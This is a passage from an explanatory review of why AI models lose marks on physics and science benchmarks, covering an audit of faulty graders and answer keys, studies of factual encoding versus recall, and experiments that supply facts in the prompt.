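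Supplying steps has a similar weakness, because one of Gao and colleagues' steps may itself involve recalling a fact. Comparing full steps with bare sub-questions helps. A sub-question such as "How many ions does each unit release?" could prompt a model to recall a stored fact or choose the right method, but it cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

Expert re-marking is the best way to distinguish errors in the exam from errors by the model, but it cannot show whether a model that answered −0.77 °C did not know the constant or knew it but failed to recall it.

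Because of these overlaps, no single test can decide between the explanations, but a sequence of tests can narrow them down. An expert would first confirm that the question and the key are sound. The researcher would then check, with thinking off, whether the model can complete a textbook passage with the value 1.86. If it can, but it solves the problem only when the prompt contains the constant, it likely failed to recall the value. If it can't complete the passage but solves the problem when given the constant, it probably didn't know the value. If it still answers −0.93 °C with the constant, the error is in its treatment of the ions or in its calculation.

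The four explanations are compatible, and one exam can contain examples of all of them. Part of the apparent disagreement about why models lose marks arises because researchers gave them different tasks. Calderon and colleagues used single facts from Wikipedia, which leave little room for derivation errors. Gao and colleagues selected coursework problems that need several steps, where such errors are far more likely.

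### Two views on what a high score shows

People also disagree about what a high score shows. Some take a high score on a broad exam as good evidence of sound knowledge, because the exam samples what a solver knows across many subjects. With many questions, lucky guesses largely average out, and knowing a narrow set of facts is not enough. Even the freezing-point question requires the solver to know a formula, a constant and the composition of a salt, and to combine them.

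MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, is a well-known exam of this kind. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, report that practitioners widely read its single score as a measure of general capability. They object that the score mainly reflects recall of facts and mixes recall with reasoning. If they are right, the score is a worse measure of reasoning but still a reasonable measure of knowledge. Their evidence is limited, because the features of the question text that they analysed explain only a small part of a question's difficulty. They also found that models strong in science and mathematics were nearly always strong in the other subjects, which fits with broad competence.

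The opposing view is that a high score shows only what a model can do on well-posed questions. The freezing-point question names the solvent, gives the concentration, states the simplifying assumption and has one right answer. A student might leave out the assumption or ask at what temperature a real solution would freeze, and a good reply would point out that the simple formula probably overstates the drop. A model can earn full marks for −2.79 °C without showing that it would add this warning, and a grader that checks only the final number ignores any false statement in the explanation.

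This view draws on the principle from educational testing that a score is valid only for uses the evidence supports. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) applies the principle to models that grade students' work, and argues that a high result on one dataset does not establish reliability. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that strong results on popular benchmarks do not imply robust reasoning on classroom problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong benchmark scores struggled with tasks in invented languages, and suggests that some benchmarks do not measure the reasoning they are meant to. Its main example of a high scorer is GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current models.

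Ansari and colleagues partly support both views. They argue that the scores match physicists' good experience with the models when the marking is fair, but they limit this conclusion to well-posed problems with definite answers.

The main disagreement is whether exam questions are a fair sample of what students and teachers ask. If they are, models with higher exam scores should also make fewer false statements in ordinary use. Otherwise, a model could improve on exams and still make false statements just as often when a question is vague or beyond its knowledge.

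## How many lost marks are the exam's fault

A lost mark should count as a gap in a model's knowledge only after someone has checked that the answer was wrong. In September 2026, a team led by researchers at Yale University did this for six physics benchmarks. Their paper, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reports that lost marks were usually the fault of the grader, the answer key or the question.

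### Who checked what

Three of the benchmarks use questions like those in existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PRISM-Physics has more advanced problems, and PHYBench goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and CritPt's challenges resemble small research projects. The team used only questions that have a definite final answer and no figures.

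For four of the benchmarks, the team reviewed only answers that the original grader had rejected. The answers came from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6-Sol tried 502 questions, with one attempt at each question in UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics and up to five at each in PHYBench and HLE-Physics. When it had up to five attempts, a question went to review only if every attempt failed. Physics PhD students then assigned one cause to each of the 250 rejected answers.

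| Benchmark | Questions tried | Rejected | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In the first three sets, 148 of the 152 rejections were grader or benchmark errors. Across all four, the figure was 238 of 250, or 95%.

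The students saw the question, the answer key, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review, which could have swayed them. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, and a third review settled each dispute. Most of the disputes (34) were over whether to fault the grader or the benchmark, which doesn't affect the number of model errors. The other 22 were over whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 had been settled as model errors, at most 34 of the 250 rejections (14%) would be the model's fault.

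However, the model was not necessarily right in the other 238 cases, because a defective question or key counted as a benchmark error whatever the model had written. Ansari and colleagues say the model often gave a correct solution in such cases, but they don't give a figure. The clearest evidence comes from the 107 rejections where the question and key were sound: the model was right in 95 and wrong in 12.

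PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use programs that compare answers by fixed rules, account for 88 of those 95 grader errors. By contrast, on HLE-Physics, where the grader is a language model, the tested model was at fault in eight of the 12 rejections on sound questions.

### A right answer that scored zero

One PHYBench question shows how a rule-based grader can fail. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

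The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top centre to each lower one makes an angle θ with the vertical, where cos θ = √(2/3) and sin θ = 1/√3. Each lower ball pushes on the top one with a force N along this line. Together the three forces support the top ball's weight P, so 3N√(2/3) = P, and N = P/√6.

The top ball pushes back just as hard, and the horizontal part of that push drives each lower ball outwards with a force of N/√3 = P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards along two directions 60° apart, which gives a combined force of √3T. Setting the two equal gives

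T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gives √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal. PHYBench's grader measures how much two formulas differ as written, and although it can award partial credit, it gave this answer zero.

The grader gave the model no credit on a PRISM-Physics question about a diver slowing down under water, even though the reviewer called the model's answers and the key identical. The visible differences are trivial, such as x(t) in place of x.

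### Defective questions and keys

Some errors in the keys are easy to confirm. One HLE-Physics question asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and its key is −√2. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be negative. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2. The reviewer found that the key's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

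The answer key for one UGPhysics question contains a conceptual mistake that an undergraduate might also make. The question is whether a particle on a damped spring can return to equilibrium sooner with less than critical damping. The key's answer is no, but the model correctly answered yes. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but a particle with less damping can swing through the equilibrium point earlier. If both start from rest, the critically damped particle approaches that point without ever reaching it.

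Other questions lack the information needed to answer them. A PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. The model replied that nobody could determine the answer, and the grader marked it wrong.

One CritPt challenge is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify whether the coupling multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators. Physicists use both conventions. A spin operator is half a Pauli matrix, and each term in the energy contains a product of two, so the answers differ by a factor of four. An expert repaired the challenge by writing out the full expression for the energy. Although Epoch AI reports an average of more than 40 hours of expert review per challenge, the Yale team's experts found defects in 21 of the 56 challenges they checked.

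### Scores before and after correction

The team then tested the models again, using the same language model to grade all the answers. They dropped defective questions from the first four benchmarks. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, experts reviewed every question in the sets they audited, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired defects where they could. The table shows mean accuracy over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

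| Benchmark | Questions before → after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

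Only some of the scores in this table are closed-book. No model had tools on the first three benchmarks, but on the last three, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected scores come from runs inside an agent program with tools enabled. Gemini 3.1 Pro never had tools, so its scores are better evidence of closed-book ability. They rose by 24 to 37 points after correction on the expert-written benchmarks, which shows that faulty exams also understate closed-book ability considerably. Gemini still missed about a third of the corrected HLE-Physics questions and almost half of the CritPt challenges.

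GPT-5.6-Sol's 55-point rise on CritPt is the hardest to interpret. Artificial Analysis had run all 70 challenges without an agent program and sent the answers to the official grading server. The Yale team could not get the official answer keys, so its experts worked out their own for 56 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those with the original wording, and repairing the questions added only about five points.

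Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the difference in evaluation and suspect grader errors like those on PHYBench. That may be right, but the tools, keys, grader and selection of challenges all changed at once. The new keys might also share a model's mistakes, because one expert handled each challenge and could use AI tools.

Other evidence also suggests that the original CritPt scores are too low. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists a top score of 35.7% on the uncorrected version, from the newer Claude Fable 5.2. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an essay by one of the audit's leaders, adds that GPT-6 Astra did no better on the uncorrected version than GPT-5.6-Sol. CritPt's makers have since released a revised version.

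### More wrong answers than the audit found

The new scores do not quite fit the audit. On UGPhysics, the students traced only one rejected answer to a mistake by the model, so GPT-5.6-Sol should have answered about 81 of the 82 remaining questions correctly. In the new runs it averaged 75.5. It failed six of the questions in at least three of four attempts, which is hard to explain by chance. Either the old grader had accepted some wrong answers, or the new grader rejected some correct ones.

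The audit cannot settle this, because nobody reviewed the accepted answers on these four benchmarks. It could find marks that the grader had wrongly withheld, but not marks that the grader had wrongly given. The answer-key check in McGee and colleagues' statistics study had a similar limitation. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, the audit covered only questions that the model failed on every attempt, so it also left out questions that the model got wrong four times and right once.

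We can also use the published scores to estimate how many misses are left. Multiplying the error rate by the number of questions gives the average number of wrong answers in one pass through each set. The table omits CritPt because the team re-tested only part of that set.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol's misses, original marking | Misses after correction | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 17.0 | 6.5 | 38% |
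| PHYBench | 73.5 | 8.5 | 12% |
| PRISM-Physics | 87.0 | 4.0 | 5% |
| HLE-Physics | 106.5 | 24.8 | 23% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 19.5 | 6.3 | 32% |

These shares are rough. They could be too low, because the model may also have reasoned badly on some of the questions the team dropped, or too high, because the new grader also makes mistakes. They are still better estimates than the audit's 5%, which comes from a sample that left out many of the model's errors. The share of lost marks caused by the exam is smallest on UGPhysics, the benchmark most like an ordinary university exam.

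### What the model still got wrong

Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions from the six corrected benchmarks for which GPT-5.6-Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. They did not count the failures by cause, but their examples involve little missing knowledge.

In one HLE-Physics problem, the model had to find three symmetry factors and add them. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. On a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp, all four attempts used a wavelength that the question excluded.

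Sometimes the model applied a sound principle where it does not hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, it treated the fragments' landing points as giving the centre of mass at one moment, but the fragments can land at different times. On a CMT-Benchmark question, it accepted that a material superconducts and overlooked a case the question explicitly allowed, in which electrons cannot move between sites.

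These are application failures, though the examples may not be typical, because the researchers chose them to illustrate recurring patterns.

### When the model corrected the experts

The same problem affects new questions written by leading physicists. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of the 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, but its initial score was lower. Suvrat Raju, one of the test's coordinators, put that score in the "late eighties", according to a post that Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*.

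*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the team gave the model the experts' solutions and asked it to locate its mistakes. The model's output identified mistakes in the experts' solutions instead. The experts checked their work and found subtle errors, and their corrected answers agreed with the model's. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his.

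If the first score was 88%, the model lost six marks, five of them because the answer key was wrong. A wrong key is unlikely to have given the model credit by luck, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some contributors used AI tools when solving their problems, so a few keys could contain the same errors a model makes.

*TheoPhysEval* avoids the kind of grading error in the rope question by assigning a number to each symbol in its prompts. The model returns a decimal, so the grading program does not have to recognise equivalent formulas. Two prompts were still ambiguous because they did not specify a convention. The team found this after the final runs and decided to accept every convention the models had used.

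The score of 49 comes from runs with web search. In the second set of runs, the models could write code but not search, so only those runs were closed-book. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems there and missed four, two of which it wrongly dismissed as impossible. Each model attempted the problems only once per condition, so a difference of three problems may be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem when it could use search, and no model solved that problem. The task is to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, and the team concedes that the intended solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". Kagan-Kans calls it something of a trick question, so it is poor evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of physics.

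### Exams without an audit

For GPT-5.6-Sol on text-only physics, then, between a twentieth and two fifths of the original misses are left for the other three explanations. That range does not carry over to other exams, because each has its own sources of error. A lecturer who marks by hand would accept P/(3√6), so the grader errors that dominate PHYBench should be rare on the thermodynamics exam that o3 took. On the Iranian entrance exams, marking only requires matching an option number, but the official key can still be wrong. The London electromagnetism question had neither problem, but models still lost marks on it for not stating an obvious fact.

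Exams in other fields have had similar defects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and checked. Humanity's Last Exam has also been cleaned up by its makers, who issued a set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, that Artificial Analysis now uses in its main index.

The Yale audit did not cover *Physics* (2025), another set of university-level problems, so it is unclear how many of the marks lost there are the exam's fault. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 89.9% and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 88.5%. On the corrected HLE-Physics, without tools, Qwen scored 26 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such different models could all score around 90% on *Physics* because about a tenth of its questions or answer keys are faulty, or because they all find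 the same tenth hard.

The audit also left out questions with figures, proofs and written explanations. Nobody has done a comparable review of the rejected answers on the engineering, statistics and doctoral entrance exams, so it is unknown what share of the marks lost there was the exam's fault.

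## Whether the facts are stored in the model

Even on a sound exam, a model may lose a mark because it lacks a fact the question depends on. Exam questions are a poor way to check for this because they mix facts with reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues at Google Research tested single facts that need no calculation. A few numbers differ between their paper, published in February 2026, and their blog post about it, published in August.

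### Ten questions about one fact

The team built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model continues the opening of the Wikipedia article from just before Paterson's name. In the other, it gets almost the same text, followed by a question asking who the bassist was. The text names the other three founders but not Paterson.

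Four closed-book questions test knowledge. Two ask who the bassist was, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the question by naming Paterson and asking for the band, again in both wordings. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these and test whether the model can recognise the answer.

Thirteen Google and OpenAI models, all released in 2025, each answered every question eight times. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other. A question's score is the number of correct responses divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, so three correct, one incorrect and four partly correct or other responses give 0.75. A model counts as encoding a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing it if it scores above 0.5 on all four closed-book questions.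 It counts as recalling the fact if it both encodes and knows it.

### Five profiles

Under these definitions, each fact has one of five profiles for each model. If a model can't supply Paterson's name after reading the article's opening and can't answer the closed-book questions, the fact is an encoding failure. If it can supply the name after reading the opening but misses one of the closed-book questions even with thinking, the fact is a recall failure. The table, from the paper, shows the share of facts in each profile.

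| Profile | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
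| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Does not encode the fact but works it out by thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking cut these shares to 11% and 12%. The blog post describes 11% and 12% as the share of facts on which the models still fail, but those figures exclude facts the models never encoded. When those facts are included, Gemini 3 Pro failed on 12.5% of the facts even with thinking, and GPT-5 failed on 16.2%.

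Calderon and colleagues argue from these figures that most errors now come from failed recall. They also argue that larger models improve more in what they store than in what they can recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a recall failure can only occur on a fact the model has encoded, so the rise is partly a side effect of better storage. Recall also improved a good deal with size, since the share of encoded facts that a model failed to recall even with thinking fell from 91% to 41%.

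Thinking helped mainly with facts the models had already encoded. Models trained to think used it to recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had not recalled directly. For facts they had not encoded, the blog post gives a recovery rate of 5–15%, while the paper's text gives 5–20%. The wider range fits the paper's results better, since GPT-5-mini's rate works out to 19%. For the best models, this rate is based on few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts and recovered about six of them.

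### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for rare facts. The researchers compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking narrowed this recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

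Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. With thinking, these figures rose to about 95% and 93%.

The difficulty largely disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the forward ones. A model that can't produce the name Love and Money may still pick it out of four options, which is one reason models can score higher on multiple choice than on written answers.

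### How much of the gap the definitions create

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge arises because encoding a fact requires passing only one of two questions, while knowing it requires passing all of another four. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would encode 99.5% of the facts but know only 75% of them. Gemini 3 Pro's actual figures, 98% and 72%, are close to these.

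Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. A fairer comparison uses only the forward questions, because both encoding questions also run forwards. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts on the forward questions, compared with 35% when it had to pass the reversed questions as well. The reversed questions therefore account for about half of its apparent recall problem. With thinking, it missed about 5% of its encoded facts on the forward questions.

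Whether the stricter standard is right depends on the use. A student who can name the bassist when given the band, but not the band when given the bassist, has learned only part of the fact, and a teacher would want to know that. But an exam that asks only in the forward direction would not reveal this weakness, so the weakness can't explain marks lost on that exam.

The paper includes several checks that answer some of these doubts:

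- The researchers varied the pass mark. Even when a model had to score above 0.99, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts, so luck on one of the two encoding questions is an unlikely explanation. Recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.
- The finding that rewording made no significant difference rests on 104 statistical tests. These compare overall success rates, though, so a model could still fail one wording on some facts and the other wording on different facts.
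- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.
- They reviewed 237 facts by hand because four leading models had all failed at least one question about them, and removed 43 with poor questions. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three errors.

None of these checks removes the difference between passing one of two questions and passing all four. But the same rule applies to popular and rare facts, so the rule alone can't explain why the models recalled so many fewer of the rare ones.

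### Clues that let a model guess

A model might also guess the answer from the surrounding text without having stored the fact. For example, an article that gives a place's name in Persian makes Iran an easy guess. The team's filters rejected cases like this and kept about 36% of the candidate answers overall. The smallest Gemma 3 model also encoded only 14% of the facts, so a model that knows little can guess few of the answers from the text. But a larger model can infer more from the same clues, so some of the facts it appears to encode may still be guesses.

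Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for recall failures with a much smaller clue. They asked 16 open-weight models factual questions, then gave them only the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token made the models less accurate, so the improvement did not come merely from starting the answer for them.

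However, a first token can also hint at the answer. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a "P" suggests Paris even to someone who never knew. To allow for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and ran each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. A city question might get "P" on one run and "L", as in London, on the other. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two first tokens similar probabilities.

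If the token worked only as a hint, the model should have been equally confident after the right token and the wrong one. Four models were more confident after the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about many of the answers, but the preference is modest, and many of the corrected errors could still be educated guesses.

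Sok and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could often reach the same answers without being given a clue. With 16 attempts and step-by-step reasoning, it got the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected. This criterion is different from Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding, though Sok and colleagues equate the two. It is also looser, because a single lucky answer in 16 is enough.

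### Why thinking helps with a single fact

It is not obvious why thinking helps a model name a bassist, since there is nothing to calculate. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent, so it can't help mainly by varying the answers and making one of the eight more likely to be right. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

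To test other explanations, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler contains no information, but accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation evidently helps by itself, but on the first set the benefit shrank once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens, and filler never worked as well as real thinking.

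The content of the thinking helps too. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and put the facts from that list into the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Recalling the earlier kings seems to have helped the model recall the tenth.

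This kind of recall depends on the model getting the earlier facts right. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

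An exam score obtained without thinking can therefore seriously understate what a model has stored. For GPT-5, more than a fifth of WikiProfile's facts were available only with thinking.

### Rarer facts and course material

The facts in WikiProfile are well documented, even those classed as rare. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that small models might plausibly have stored, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to other sources.

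Models do much worse on more obscure material. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open-weight models on 791,060 little-known facts in Arabic and English. Each model left 67–93% of the facts unknown in each language, and different models tended to miss the same ones. With more thinking, the models mostly took longer and still answered incorrectly. These results would be expected if the facts were missing from the models, but the study did not separately test whether they were stored, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones.

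A model's size also limits how much it can store. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with eight billion parameters would hold about two gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with size within one family of models. The best models may therefore not store every measured constant or specialist result, even though they store nearly all Wikipedia facts.

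Most undergraduate courses rely on well-known facts. The freezing-point constant of water and Ohm's law appear in many textbooks and worked solutions, so a leading model has very probably stored them. This is an inference, because nobody has run WikiProfile's test on the contents of a course. The result could be different for an advanced optional course that relies on tables of material properties.

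Recall may also be harder on exam problems than on WikiProfile because, as in the freezing-point example, exam problems do not ask for the fact directly. In Li and colleagues' KRUX experiments, models did better even when told facts they already knew, which suggests that this difference matters.

### Paired science problems

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tried to separate facts from reasoning in science problems. They used a language model to help build 144 pairs of short problems in physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in each pair are meant to require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of a gas, which requires PV = nRT, and the chemistry problem is to find the pH of a weak acid, which requires pH = −log√(KₐC). Both involve recalling a formula, substituting the given values and calculating.

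Abdaljalil and colleagues made five comparisons between a model with thinking and one without. In two, they switched thinking on and off in the same model, and in the other three they compared different models. The problems came in pairs, and the researchers recorded a gain when the thinking model solved a problem that the other had missed. In 63 of the 69 pairs with a gain, the gain was on only one of the two problems. The researchers call these 63 gains knowledge-dependent, because better reasoning should have helped with both problems. They conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall the facts they need.

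However, chance alone would produce an even more lopsided result. Across the five comparisons, the thinking versions gained 75 problems. If these had fallen at random, about 97% of the pairs with a gain would have had it on one side only, compared with the 91% the researchers found. Each version answered each problem only once, and thinking made almost no overall difference to two of the models. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine, so many of their gains are probably random variation between runs.

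Six pairs improved on both sides, compared with about two expected by chance. This may mean that thinking sometimes helped with the shared steps, but the evidence is weak because four of the six pairs come from a single comparison between two different models.

A one-sided gain can also have causes other than knowledge. One problem may be harder than its partner, and the researchers acknowledge that their 91% is an upper bound for this reason. The answer key may also be wrong. One of their sample pairs asks for the probability that an average falls within a given range, and the key gives 0.6247 for both problems. That is correct for the physics problem, but the answer to the chemistry problem is about 0.88. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for only one, and the researchers could count this as a knowledge-dependent gain. Both problems also rely on the same theorem from statistics,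 although the two problems in a pair are supposed to require different knowledge.

The models are also old. They include o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and none is close to the current frontier. *IsoSci* shows that gains on one problem seldom carried over to its partner, but it can't show that a missing fact was the reason. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the models the formula for each problem and see whether the difference disappeared.

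## Whether supplying the knowledge restores the marks

The most direct way to test whether a model lost a mark because it didn't know or didn't recall a fact is to put the fact in the prompt and see whether the model then gets the mark. Several research teams have run versions of this test, but the results are easy to misread without the right comparison.

### A test with four conditions

Suppose a model misses 100 questions on a chemistry exam, and an examiner asks it those questions again in four separate runs. In one run, the prompt stays the same. In another, it also contains the facts that each question requires, such as water's freezing-point constant. A third run supplies the steps instead, meaning the sub-questions of a worked solution without their answers, such as how many ions each unit of the salt releases. The last run supplies both. The results might look like this (the numbers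 are invented):

| Condition | Right answers out of 100 | Gain over asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 20 | – |
| Facts given | 45 | 25 |
| Steps given | 50 | 30 |
| Facts and steps given | 80 | 60 |

The model recovered 20 marks without any help. Its output is partly random, and the examiner picked these 100 questions because the model had just missed them, so they include some that it often gets right. For example, if it has an even chance on 40 of them and no chance on the other 60, it will get about 20 right the second time. Without the unaided rerun, the examiner would attribute 45 marks to the supplied facts, which added only 25.

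Chance can matter even more with strong models. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on *Humanity's First Exam* imply that it missed a quarter of the questions at least once, but answered those questions correctly in about 80% of attempts. Asking them again could therefore recover many of its lost marks.

In the example, supplying facts alone added 25 marks and supplying steps alone added 30. Supplying both added 60, more than the combined 55, so at least five questions needed both. The last 20 questions stayed wrong even with both, which suggests slips, or faults in the questions or the answer key. These estimates are rough because supplying either facts or steps can give away part of the other.

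An examiner can also give the model the whole exam under each condition, instead of only the questions it missed. Chance then affects every condition equally, and the ordinary closed-book score is the baseline. Most of the studies below do this, but none includes all four conditions.

### Facts taken from a stronger model's thinking

Li and colleagues used a procedure they call KRUX to supply facts to models. They gave a science question to DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and saved its thinking. DeepSeek-R1 then reduced that thinking to a list of general statements, each of which made sense without the question. For the freezing-point question, one statement might be that dissolved particles lower a solvent's freezing point in proportion to their number. The researchers put the list before the question and gave both to a smaller model. They manually checked the statements from 300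 samples of thinking and found none that referred to details of the question or gave away part of the answer.

The smaller models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained reasoning versions of each on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, science problems or both, and included similar versions from other groups. The table shows scores on GPQA, the larger question set that GPQA-Diamond comes from, and on LabBench, which tests knowledge for biology research.

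| Model and prompt | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GPQA | Qwen, LabBench | Llama, LabBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, question only | 35.3% | 28.1% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Original model with statements from its own thinking | 34.2% | 29.1% | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Original model with DeepSeek-R1's statements | 47.2% | 43.6% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| Best reasoning-trained version, question only | 41.6% | 39.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

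With DeepSeek-R1's statements, the original models beat the best reasoning-trained versions in every column by more than 10% in relative terms, or four to six percentage points. The second row is a control, because the longer prompt adds only text that the model had already produced. Scores barely changed in that row, so the gain from DeepSeek-R1's statements must come from their content.

The reasoning-trained versions also improved when they received the statements. On GPQA, the versions trained on both mathematics and science rose from about 40% to about 55%. Facts and reasoning training evidently help in different ways, since the gains from one add to the gains from the other. But with both, these models still missed about 45% of the questions.

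Li and colleagues then tested whether a model benefits from being given facts it already knows. They took statements from the versions trained only on mathematics, whose training had added no science, and turned them into quiz questions. The original models answered 71–82% of these correctly, about the same as the mathematics-trained versions. The statements still helped the original Qwen model, which scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, when given them and 59.0% when given its own. This fits Calderon and colleagues' view that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The result is not conclusive, because the original Qwen model got 18% of the MMLU-Pro quiz questions wrong, and those unfamiliar facts could account for much of a gain of less than five points.

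The statements may also reveal how to solve the problem. A chemistry textbook contains thousands of facts, and choosing the relevant few is a large part of solving a problem. DeepSeek-R1's list contains the facts it used, so the list outlines a solution even if no statement mentions the question. The control in the second row can't rule this out, because a list drawn from a model's own failed attempt outlines only the approach that failed.

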